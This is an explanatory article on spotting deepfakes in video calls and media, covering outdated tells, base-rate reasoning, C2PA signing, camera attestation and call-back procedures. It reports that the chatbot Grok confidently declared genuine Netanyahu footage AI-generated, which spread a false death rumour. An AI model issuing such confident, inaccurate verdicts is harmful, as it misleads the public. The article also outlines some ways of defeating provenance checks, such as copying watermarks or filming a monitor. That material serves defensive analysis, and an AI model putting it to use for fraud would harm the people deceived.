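In July 2022, well after deepfakes could blink, social media users claimed that a 17-second clip of a speech by US President Joe Biden was fake because he did not blink in it. One post, shared almost 40,000 times, said that a normal person blinks 15 to 20 times a minute, according to the BBC's *False claims of 'deepfake' President Biden go viral* (2022). The clip contained a cut, so it did not show 17 continuous seconds. Vice's *Is Joe Biden Dead, Replaced by 10 Different Deepfake Body Doubles?* points out that he blinked normally in the full 11-minute speech.

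Even without the cut, the clip was too short to show much. At 4.5 blinks a minute, a 17-second clip would contain about 1.3 blinks on average. If blinks came at random, about 28% of such clips would contain none (e^−1.275 = 0.28).

### Netanyahu's sixth finger

The largest such episode began on 12 March 2026, when Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave his first press conference since the start of the war with Iran. Someone posted a blurry still on X in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. "AI does", the post said of extra fingers, and it asked whether Netanyahu was "no more". It received nearly five million views, Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?*

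The still came from a real broadcast. *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (Thompson, 2026) traced it to 34 seconds into the official video, when Netanyahu points with both index fingers. A shadow briefly forms by a crease at the side of his right palm, making the edge of the palm look like another finger. The frames just before and after show five fingers. In the still, logos and captions from several news channels almost entirely hid the original government logo.

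Fact-checkers explained this within a day; *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* (Tuquero, 2026) was published on 13 March. On the same day, answers to users from Grok, the chatbot built into X, stated that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" and called this "a classic AI artifact". Grok had also failed to find a matching original video. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how such answers made the rumour look like a technical finding.

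Netanyahu then posted more videos to prove that he was alive, and people found a reason to doubt each one:

| Date | Genuine video | Reason people gave for doubting it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Press conference | A sixth finger | Shadow at the edge of the palm |
| 15 March | Ordering coffee and showing both hands | Coffee that did not spill, stains that vanished, a till that seemed to show 2024 | Video compression and a cut between shots; the till showed 2026 |
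| 16 March | Meeting people outdoors | A ring that disappeared in some frames | Probably compression or dropped frames |
| 17 March | Walking with Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador | Grok called it AI-generated | Huckabee had been there |

Grok also called the café video a deepfake. NDTV's *Sorry. You Blew It* reports that Huckabee replied to Grok's verdict on the last video with "Sorry, Grok. You blew it." Community Notes attached a warning to the genuine outdoor video because of the ring.

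Detection software gave conflicting results. Sceptics shared a result from one tool that rated the café video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools rated it genuine. The human rights organisation WITNESS sent the video to three independent teams, who used several kinds of detector and concluded that it was very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged the area around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. The video also matched the café's own photos and earlier pictures of its interior, evidence that did not depend on how his face or hands looked.

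*A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. The supposed finger was only one source of the rumours, which had begun three days before the press conference. A post about an interrupted interview with the US Treasury secretary drew 8.3 million views, more than the finger did. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates wartime misinformation, told Chowdhury that people start with a conclusion and look for evidence to fit it. When someone corrected the claim about the finger, they moved on to the next oddity. Better advice about hands might therefore have removed one argument without changing many people's minds.

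### Why extra fingers were once a good sign

Early image generators often drew hands badly. Dynamic Business notes that a hand has 27 bones and 29 joints, and that its outline changes with every movement. Photos also show hands from many angles, with some fingers hidden behind others. A generator could learn what fingers look like and where they tend to be without learning that a hand has five.

Jeremy Carrasco, who runs a publication about AI-generated media, told Thomas Germain for a March 2026 BBC column that the best tools had stopped adding fingers years before the Netanyahu video. A generator good enough to produce the rest of the press conference would not have made that mistake. Madan's *How to distinguish a real person from a deepfake?* reprints the column in full.

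Counting fingers was also poorly suited to live calls. A face swap doesn't change the hands of the person on camera, so most live fakes would pass a finger count even with software from 2020.

Searching a long video frame by frame makes a false alarm much more likely. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows a shadow or blur that looks like an extra finger. A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames, so the chance of at least one such frame is about 83% (1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰⁰). This is a rough estimate because neighbouring frames are not independent. But if thousands of people search, someone will probably find something odd in almost any genuine video.

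### How old tips stay in circulation

Most of the old tests still appear in current advice. *How to recognize a deepfake*, from the well-known security company Kaspersky, recommends watching the caller's blinking and asking them to turn sideways and to wave a hand in front of their face. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* lists six fingers among the classic mistakes. Gadget Review's *The Simple Test People Are Using to Catch Deepfake Scammers* covers the three-finger test, as do Huntress and Dynamic Business.

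| Page | Date | Older test | How the page presents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | April 2025 | Extra fingers | A mistake that AI tools often still make |
| Huntress | 2026 | Fingers in front of the face | Includes warnings from Colman and Ahmed |
| Gadget Review | 2026 | Fingers in front of the face | Current models struggle with fingers, but no single test is reliable |
| Dynamic Business | Undated | Fingers in front of the face | Useful only "with major caveats" |
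| Kaspersky | Undated | Blinking, sideways turn, hand in front of the face | Useful signs, with the turn as the most reliable |

Five pages are too few to show how common the advice is, but they suggest that the hand test now usually comes with a warning, probably because news coverage of the test also reported its weakness. Kaspersky gives no such warning about the blinking test, although deepfakes could blink as early as 2018.

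Kaspersky also broadens the original blinking test, giving 10 to 20 blinks a minute as normal and saying that some deepfakes blink too rarely and others too often. Bongo would have failed this test, and so would many people reading from a script. Adding "too often" makes more genuine people look suspicious without helping much against a face swap.

The sideways turn shows how a tip can be repeated without its date. Kaspersky cites Metaphysic as confirming that head rotation is the most reliable test "at present", but Metaphysic's article dates from August 2022. The advice may still be sound, but readers can't tell that it is more reliable than the blinking tip, because the page presents both the same way.

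Dynamic Business gives a correct warning but explains it wrongly. It says that live deepfake systems now have special modules for reconstructing hands, whereas an occlusion mask leaves the real hand unaltered.

The same pages also contain advice that does not depend on flaws in the picture. Kaspersky recommends ending the call and contacting the person another way, which it calls the surest check. But a reader may stop after one of the easier tests.

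### What warnings do to belief in genuine video

Advice about deepfakes also reminds people that any video might be fake. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments on the effect of such a reminder.

In the first experiment, researchers filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and also made a face-swapped version. They randomly assigned 1,396 people to watch the real video or the deepfake, and half of each group saw a warning above it. The warning said that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said, but gave no advice on how to recognise a fake.

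Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the real video. People became more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that warnings raise suspicion of real videos more than of deepfakes.

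The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants in the analysis knew Romney's party, so the statement was likely to surprise them. With the warning, the share who thought the clip was a deepfake rose from 24.2% to 34.6%. Warned participants were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

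Ternovski and colleagues used online volunteers and placed the warning directly above the clip. Someone who reads an article months before receiving a call might react less strongly, and the experiments did not measure how long the effect lasts. The warning was also deliberately worded like alarming news coverage. Guo and colleagues' general training is a closer test of detection tips, and it also made people reject some genuine photos.

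Later findings are mixed. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) cites one experiment in which warnings doubled the share of people who identified a deepfake, though almost 80% still failed. It cites another in which groups that were good at recognising deepfakes still tended to call real videos fake. A researcher reports in The Conway Daily Sun that both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Warnings can evidently help people spot fakes, though some of the gain may come from people answering "fake" more often.

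Germain's column describes an informal version of the experiment on a live call. He told an aunt that she would hear either him or an AI copy, then called her himself. She was about 90% sure at first but became less certain as they talked. When Germain said he might prefer a black sweater to the gold one they had discussed, she thought the answer sounded robotic. One call proves little, but it shows how a warning can make an ordinary remark seem fake.

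People with something to hide benefit when viewers distrust genuine videos. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports evidence from several studies that politicians can gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. An outdated list of tells makes this claim easier to make, because the politician's supporters can nearly always find a missing blink or a strange hand in a real video.

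People with no public role can also be wrongly suspected. Ternovski and colleagues describe a 2021 case in which Pennsylvania police accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

### Callers who cannot do the test

Some real people will fail a physical test every time. In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, who had survived an acid attack, went to an ICICI Bank branch in India to open an account. NDTV reported that staff insisted she blink to prove her photo was live, which her injuries made impossible. Prasun petitioned the Supreme Court, which on 30 April 2025 ordered the authorities to make digital identity checks accessible to people with disabilities. Simte (2025), in *Access Denied?*, notes that the petitions also covered people with visual impairments.

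Although the bank's requirement was a general liveness check rather than a deepfake test, it shows both harms of an outdated test. It excluded a genuine customer, and a fraudster using a face swap could have passed by blinking.

Other gestures also exclude some callers. A caller with a stiff neck may not be able to turn to a full profile, and one with a tremor or paralysis may not be able to hold up three fingers. A blind caller may miss an instruction on the screen. The petitioners in Prasun's case asked for offline or in-person alternatives for people who cannot blink. Letting callers choose a gesture would help some of them, but it would also let a fraudster choose the one that their software handles best.

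A niqab or medical mask hides much of the area that a face swap replaces, including the lower edge of the new face, so the recipient has little to examine. Holding a hand in front of the mask tests almost nothing. Asking the caller to uncover their face may be unreasonable, so the recipient needs a check that does not involve seeing it.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found across three studies that both ordinary video distortions and deepfake flaws can make a video less credible. Kaspersky reasonably treats a low-quality stream as a warning sign, because scammers often imitate bad connections to hide flaws. But genuine callers have bad connections too, so a blurry picture is weak evidence of whether a caller is genuine.

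### What a pass and a failure are worth

The main argument for keeping the old tests is that they are free and still catch fraudsters whose software is old or badly set up. Even Haotian AI had trouble with spread fingers in May 2026. Throwing out a test as soon as one fake passes it would let these fraudsters through.

How much the result should change the recipient's mind depends on how often fakes and genuine callers fail. Suppose a company receives 100 suspicious calls, of which 10 are fake, and 5% of genuine callers fail the test because of a bad connection or a misunderstanding. The table shows what happens as the software improves:

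| Fakes that fail the test | Chance that a caller who fails is fake | Chance that a caller who passes is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, for example, five fakes and 4.5 genuine callers fail on average, so 53% of the callers who fail are fake (5/9.5). The other five fakes pass, along with 85.5 genuine callers, so 5.5% of the callers who pass are fake (5/90.5).

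When the share of fakes that fail a detection test drops from 95% to 50%, a failure is still a good reason to suspect the caller, but a caller who passes is about nine times as likely to be fake as before. The recipient would not notice the change, because a pass looks the same in both cases. Once only 10% of fakes fail, a pass is almost no evidence that the caller is genuine, and a failure is more likely to come from a genuine caller than from a fake one.

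A failure is also weaker evidence of a fake if genuine callers often fail. If 30% of them did, only about 16% of the failures in the second row would come from fake callers (5 out of 5 + 27). A hand that vanishes when the caller covers their face is therefore better evidence than an odd shape that someone found after searching thousands of frames. The recipient has decided in advance what would count as a failure, and a real hand seldom disappears.

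The likelihood of a fake before any test is done also matters. Hagin told Chowdhury that calling a random TikTok video fake requires much less proof than calling a video from an official government account fake. A stranger who offers to recover stolen money deserves suspicion from the start, and passing the hand test should do little to reduce it.

FrankonFraud's *Deepfake Scammer Exposed With 3 Finger Test* says the man in Browning's video resisted the test because he knew it would distort his fake face, though nobody confirmed that the face was fake. A refusal is most informative when the request is easy and honest callers normally agree to it, so refusing to raise a hand should count for more than refusing to stick out a tongue. A refusal should count for much less if the caller has a disability or the request would embarrass them in front of colleagues.

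Passing several checks is stronger evidence that a caller is real than passing one, but it is not proof. During a video call, Germain asked Farid whether there was anything he could do at that moment to prove that he was not an AI. Farid said no, even though he had noticed a shadow that moved consistently, a reflection in Germain's glasses and the sound of typing, all of which made a fake less likely.

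## 2021 to 2026: signed media, verified callers and call-backs as replacements

Evidence from outside the image can be stronger than anything a caller does on camera. Since 2021, camera makers have begun to sign photos and videos, and phone companies to vouch for the numbers behind calls. In an older method that needs no new technology, the recipient hangs up and calls the person back on a number they already have.

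### How C2PA signs a file

The best-known signing system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group of technology and media companies that launched in 2021. Provenance here means a signed record of where a piece of media came from and how people edited it. C2PA (2025) explains how its standard attaches such a record to a photo, video, sound recording or document:

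1. The camera or editing program calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel does.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a set of statements about the file. The manifest must contain the hash and a list of what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited".
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds that key.
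5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and looks for the authority on C2PA's trust list.

If a forger alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the forger also changes the hash in the manifest to match, the signature is no longer valid. The forger can sign the new manifest with a different key, but no authority on the trust list will have certified that key.

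Software that checks signed media needs a trust list of accepted signers, which is easy to overlook. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), an audit of clips from commercial AI video generators, warns that a valid signature alone does not rule out a signer who issued their own certificate. The audit's checking software accepted only certain signers and gave the right answer in all 18 of its deliberate tests, including three with forged signers. Products relied on an interim trust list until C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one.

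A C2PA credential that passes every check shows that the record is intact and comes from a trusted signer, but not that the picture is true. In the audit, 187 AI-generated clips had valid signatures from the service that made them. This is how the system is meant to work, because the signature shows where the clip came from. The World Privacy Forum, which reviewed the standard, notes that it is not built to look for signs of a deepfake.

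### Nikon's signed pug

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photos. Eight days later it confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that in multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, the camera would sign a photo that a camera without a certificate had taken. Horshack then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's own file format, and the camera signed that too.

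Nikon cancelled all the certificates it had issued and told customers that photos signed with them could no longer serve as proof of origin. This applied to honest photographers' pictures as well as Horshack's fake image of a pug.

The cancellation also did not fully work. A camera that never connected to Nikon's online service kept its certificate and could keep signing. The available checking tools checked for cancelled certificates only if the user changed a setting, so the pug still passed by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures failed.

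### Why a video call breaks the signature

A C2PA hash covers the exact bytes of a file. C2PA notes that social media sites often change a picture's size or quality, so it no longer matches its hash even when nobody can see the difference. During a video call, the caller's app compresses each frame and lowers the quality when the connection is poor, and the meeting service may compress the video again for people on small screens. The recipient's app never receives the bytes the camera produced, so it has nothing to compare with the camera's hash.

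For files, C2PA offers a way round this. Software can put an invisible watermark in the picture and use it later to find a stored copy of the manifest. A watermark can also carry a signed message, but *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) describes a weakness in that design. An attacker can estimate the watermark in one video and add it to another, and the signature still passes because it covers only the hidden message, not the picture. A fraudster could try to copy a watermark from genuine footage to a face swap in this way.

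Live video poses a further problem because a recording cannot be hashed until it is finished. In January 2026, version 2.3 of the standard added a method for broadcasts and streaming (C2PA, 2026). Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) explains that the broadcaster divides the video into segments, typically one to ten seconds long, and signs each one separately. Each signature also covers the segment's position, so a player can detect altered or moved segments.

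The broadcaster can save data by sending the full manifest only once, at the start, along with temporary session keys for checking the later signatures. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) describes a trial in which this increased the amount of data by 0.56%. Earlier work had reported an increase of about 5% for sending a manifest with every segment.

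Segments this long add too much delay for conversation. A player cannot check a segment until all of it has arrived, so even one-second segments would add a second of delay in each direction. The upper limit on delay in the phone-network guidance is 400 milliseconds.

Missing data would also cause false alarms. At 1.5 megabits a second, one second of video fills about 156 packets of 1,200 bytes. If 1% of packets never arrive, only about 21% of one-second segments will be complete (0.99¹⁵⁶ = 0.21), and the signature will fail on the rest even without tampering. If each frame were signed separately, at about five packets a frame, about 95% of frames would be complete. Call software can resend lost packets, but that takes time too.

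The new method also does not cover WebRTC, the system behind most calls in a web browser. IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026) describes a demonstration, planned for a broadcasting trade show that September, that embeds the signatures in the compressed video so they can travel over WebRTC. The signatures would survive if a server only forwarded the video, but would still break if it compressed the video again. By early December, no major meeting service appeared to offer C2PA signing for participants' live video.

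### A device that vouches for its camera

Signing video inside the meeting app would not stop a face swap, because the app accepts video from any virtual camera and would sign the fake. Protection has to start at the camera, with a cryptographic statement (an attestation) that a particular device captured the picture.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that existing security chips can protect the signing key and confirm that nobody has modified the signing software. But the system must also protect everything that goes into the chip, and most applications would need substantial redesign to do that.

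Apple has built such a system for photos. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA cameras attach the record after capture, so a fault at any later step can break the chain without the viewer noticing. Apple sells the alternative, but Nikon's experience supports the point. On the iPhone 18 Pro, the sensor in the main camera signs the picture itself. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the signature as

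σ = Sign(sensor's private key, *R* ‖ *h*)

where *R* is the raw picture, *h* is a hash of information about the time and the device, and ‖ means that the software joins the two. A separate security chip in the phone then signs a hash of σ. The phone sends the raw picture to Apple's servers, which check both signatures, turn the picture into an ordinary photo and sign the result. A fraudster who inserted a fake face through software would not have the sensor's signature.

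This works for single photos in a special mode, but a call needs at least 15 frames a second. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes an attempt to protect a live camera feed with a small Sony camera, a reprogrammable chip and a Raspberry Pi computer. The chip could not encrypt high-resolution video fast enough without dedicated cryptographic circuits. A signing webcam is therefore possible, but people would have to buy new hardware.

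Honest callers also change their picture, for example by blurring their background, and the sensor never signed those altered frames. The blurring software would have to be trustworthy and add its own signature, which brings back the kind of editing chain that Apple criticises.

### A real camera pointed at a fake

Camera attestation shows that a camera recorded the footage, but the camera may have been filming a fake. A fraudster could run a face swap on a good monitor and point a camera that signs its video at the screen. Software can look for glare or the flatness of a screen, but that is another perceptual check, one based on how the picture looks.

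*RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which a humanoid robot wears a real person's face and speaks with a cloned voice. The camera would film a solid object under real light, so the video would contain no edited pixels. Chen and Xu did not build such a robot. They tested existing detection software on public recordings of a talking robot whose face is clearly not human. Before the test, they set each program to flag as fake 5% of the genuine frames in a standard collection.

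| Program | Built to detect | Robot frames flagged, 39 clips | Robot frames flagged, one separate clip | Genuine human frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniFASNet | Photos, screens and masks | 100% | 100% | 14.1% |
| AENet | Photos, screens and masks | 98.2% | 0% | 4.9% |
| MN3 | Photos, screens and masks | 18.3% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Effort | Deepfakes | 99.9% | 86.9% | 10.9% |
| SRM | Deepfakes | 99.5% | 100% | 11.6% |
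| F3Net | Deepfakes | 96.7% | 100% | 14.7% |
| Xception | Deepfakes | 46.7% | 95.9% | 10.3% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Deepfakes | 6.4% | 0% | 11.0% |
| SBI | Deepfakes | 4.4% | 99.1% | 6.7% |

The human frames in the last column went through roughly the same cropping and compression as the 39 robot clips. Several deepfake detectors did well, but apparently because the robot looked odd. Chen and Xu also had a synthetic video of the same robot. When they hid everything except the face, three of the six detectors gave the real robot a higher fake score than the synthetic one, which is the reverse of what they should do. Moderate compression also cut the share of robot frames that Effort flagged to 33%.

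Chen and Xu expect a realistic robot to pass the hand and head-turn tests, because a hand in front of a solid face looks normal. Nobody has tested this. They also suggest a pulse check might work better on a robot than on a face swap, since silicone has no blood flow. For now, a monitor is much cheaper than a lifelike robot and defeats camera attestation in the same way.

### Verified accounts in meetings

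A meeting service can verify the account a caller uses. Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet can keep out people who have not signed in, and a company can limit a meeting to its own staff. An outsider with a perfect face swap then has to break into an account to join.

The name shown under a caller's picture is much weaker evidence of identity. *Lightweight Call Signaling and Peer-to-Peer Control of WebRTC Video Conferencing* (2026) notes that many web-based meeting apps let people choose any display name. In the paper's calling app, anyone who obtains a user's login token (a secret code that works like a password) can pose as that user. The app could prevent this by linking the token to a private key on the user's device, so a thief would need both. Without such protection, a stolen account makes a face swap more convincing, because the service appears to confirm the name.

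*Zoom can now tell you for sure* (Hale, October 2026) reports on a link between Zoom and World ID. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives each person a credential showing that they are a unique human. The headline is too strong, because a fraudster can get this credential too. It helps against impersonation only if the service ties it to the name and face in the meeting, and only for people who have enrolled.

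Other services are adding detection software, which warns of possible fraud but does not confirm anyone's identity. *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to let other companies' detectors show warnings in Teams meetings from November. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) describes similar products from Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop, which check for fraud throughout a conversation.

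### Signed phone numbers

Fraudsters have long been able to make a false number appear on the recipient's phone. The STIR/SHAKEN technical standards make this harder, and the United States required large phone companies to use them on their internet-based networks from 30 June 2021.

The caller's phone company signs a short message containing both numbers, the time and one of three ratings:

- **Full:** the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number.
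- **Partial:** it knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to the number.
- **Gateway:** it knows only where the call entered its network.

The recipient's phone company checks the signature and may display a mark such as "verified". The mark applies only to the number, so a fraudster who rents one legally can get a full rating and then speak in a cloned voice. The system also doesn't cover calls made within apps such as WhatsApp.

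Older parts of the phone network drop the signature, so the recipient can't tell whether a missing signature means an old network or a forged call. *BVI* (2026) proposes that each phone company along the route sign a record of the number it received. The recipient's phone creates a random code for every call, so nobody can reuse records from an earlier one. The result can be "consistent", "inconsistent" or, if fewer than two companies took part, "unknown". Someone would have to pay for each record, and even a consistent result would not show who is speaking.

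### Cryptography ages too

Signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody can currently solve quickly, but someone may find a way. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) had committed eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to supporting a faster move to those standards.

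The public cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect signed media or calls. In Apple's photo system, for example, the final signature already includes a post-quantum algorithm, but the sensor signs with an older one, ECDSA P-256, according to Husain and Nguyen. If ECDSA P-256 turned out to be weak, a forger might be able to imitate the sensor, and Apple's servers would then add a strong signature to a false picture. The sensor creates its key in the factory, so a software update might not fix this.

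A live call is less exposed than an archive because its signature has to stay secure for minutes rather than decades. Replacement standards are also ready, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them by mid-2027.

### Arup, Ferrari and the second channel

In January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but a video meeting with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues removed those doubts. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

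Hong Kong police later said that the fraudsters had prerecorded the fake meeting and hardly interacted with the employee. The best-known deepfake call was therefore probably not a real-time deepfake, and almost any question that needed a specific answer might have exposed it.

The employee had two sources, a message and a meeting, but the fraudsters controlled both. An out-of-band check uses a channel the caller does not control. The enquiry to head office was such a check, and it would have prevented the loss if it had come before the transfers.

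A Ferrari executive exposed an impostor that July. According to Bloomberg, he received WhatsApp messages about a confidential deal from an unfamiliar number. The sender appeared to be the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. In the call that followed, the caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well, but the executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone. When he said he needed to confirm who was calling and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

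The question worked because only Vigna was likely to know the answer. It would have failed if the fraudster had been reading Vigna's email and the recommendation was there. An agreed code word is easier to use but also easier to forget or give away. A fraudster can ask the victim to say the word first, for instance. A company can use codes that change every 30 seconds instead. In simplified form:

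code = HMAC(*K*, ⌊*t*/30⌋) mod 1,000,000

Here *K* is a secret stored on both people's phones, *t* is the time in seconds, and HMAC is a function that combines the two so that the code reveals nothing useful about *K*. A guess has a one in a million chance of being right. But a fraudster can phone the real Vigna on another pretext, ask him for the current code and repeat it within the 30 seconds.

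Huntress recommends fixed rules over on-the-spot questions. Staff should call back on a known number before any wire transfer, have two people approve a payment to a new supplier, and confirm any executive's request through a second channel. A fixed rule also removes the embarrassment of checking, since the employee is following procedure and not accusing the boss of being a fake.

A call-back works only if the number reaches the real person. A number taken from the suspicious email or supplied by the caller leads back to the fraudster. A criminal can also persuade a phone company to move the real person's number to a new SIM card, or break into the company directory and change the number listed there. These attacks take more work than a face swap, and the fraudster has to prepare them for each victim. A more ordinary weakness is that the real boss may be asleep or on a plane while the caller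 insists that the payment cannot wait.

Second approvals depend on the two people judging separately. If each approver would miss 20% of fraudulent requests and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. If they both attend the same convincing fake meeting, the figure could be close to 20%. The second approver should therefore stay off the call and check the contract and the bank details instead.

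These methods help little between strangers, who share no secret, key or trusted number. The man who offered to recover Browning's cryptocurrency claimed to work for a fake company, so anyone who called its number would presumably have reached the same gang. In such cases, the recipient needs an independent source that can confirm who the caller is, such as a regulator, a bank or an official company register.

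### One payment request

Suppose a clerk gets a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the chief financial officer. The caller wants $400,000 sent to a new supplier by the end of the day. The caller could be a fraudster using a good live face swap, or the real officer calling from a hotel on a borrowed tablet.

| Check | Result with the fraudster | Result with the real officer | How a fraudster could still pass |
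|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the face | Probably passes | Passes, unless the picture is poor | Switch on an occlusion mask |
| Passive detector | May or may not warn | Usually no warning | Use a program the detector has not seen |
| Signed camera | No signature | No signature, because the tablet is too old | Point a signed camera at a monitor |
| Company account | Not signed in | May not be signed in | Steal the officer's login |
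| Question about a shared event | Wrong answer or an excuse | Right answer | Read the officer's email |
| Call-back to a number on file | The officer denies making the request | The officer confirms it | Take over the officer's number |
| Second approval | A colleague finds no contract | A colleague finds the contract | Forge the paperwork as well |

A signed phone number would matter only if the request came by phone. Even then, a fraudster's own number could have a full rating, so the clerk would still have to compare the number with the one on file.

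The signed camera and the company account block the fraudster, but they may also block the real officer. The call-back gives the right answer whether the caller is the fraudster or the real officer, and it takes a few minutes. However, the real officer may be passing on a request from a fake supplier, so the clerk should also call the supplier on a number from an earlier contract or an independent register.

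### Replace the old tests or keep them

The main argument for replacing perceptual checks is that a call-back to the real financial officer works just as well however convincing the fake is, while a hand test becomes less useful as the software improves. If the company calls back before every large payment anyway, the test can only add delay or give the clerk false confidence.

The argument for keeping perceptual tells is that nobody calls back after every conversation, so something has to make people suspicious. At Ferrari, a mechanical tone helped prompt the question about the book. C2PA likewise presents its credentials as an addition to fact-checking and deepfake detection. A sensible compromise is to call back when a picture or voice seems strange, but never to skip a call-back because it seems normal. This still catches crude fakes and avoids most of the harm when a good one passes.

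Incomplete adoption is a serious objection to signed media in particular. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working applications, but the most secure versions reach few people. Canon (2026) began offering its system for two camera models to news organisations in May. Apple Reference Image is optional and works only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature was unavailable in China at launch, and that people in the European Union could view the verified photos but not take them.

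Signing also raises privacy problems. Apple argues that C2PA can endanger photographers in dangerous places by linking a picture to a person or device. Apple's own design has also drawn criticism because its servers must handle the raw photo. Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of the system with two versions of the server program. Both passed the same security checks and returned identical photos, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data, enough to rebuild a small copy of the picture almost exactly. They do not claim that Apple does this, only that checking which program is running does not show what it keeps. An identity system based on iris scans requires even more trust.

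Wider adoption would make a missing signature more informative, but it would also make life harder for people without one. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 video calls, of which 100 are fake, and no fake has a valid camera signature:

| Genuine callers with a signed camera | Genuine callers without one | Chance that an unsigned call is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,405 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 2.0% |
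| 95% | 495 | 16.8% |

When 5% of genuine calls are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence of a fake, but at 95% it is a good reason to call back. If the bank refused unsigned calls at 95%, though, it would turn away 495 genuine customers to stop 100 fakes, and many of those customers would probably have older or cheaper phones.
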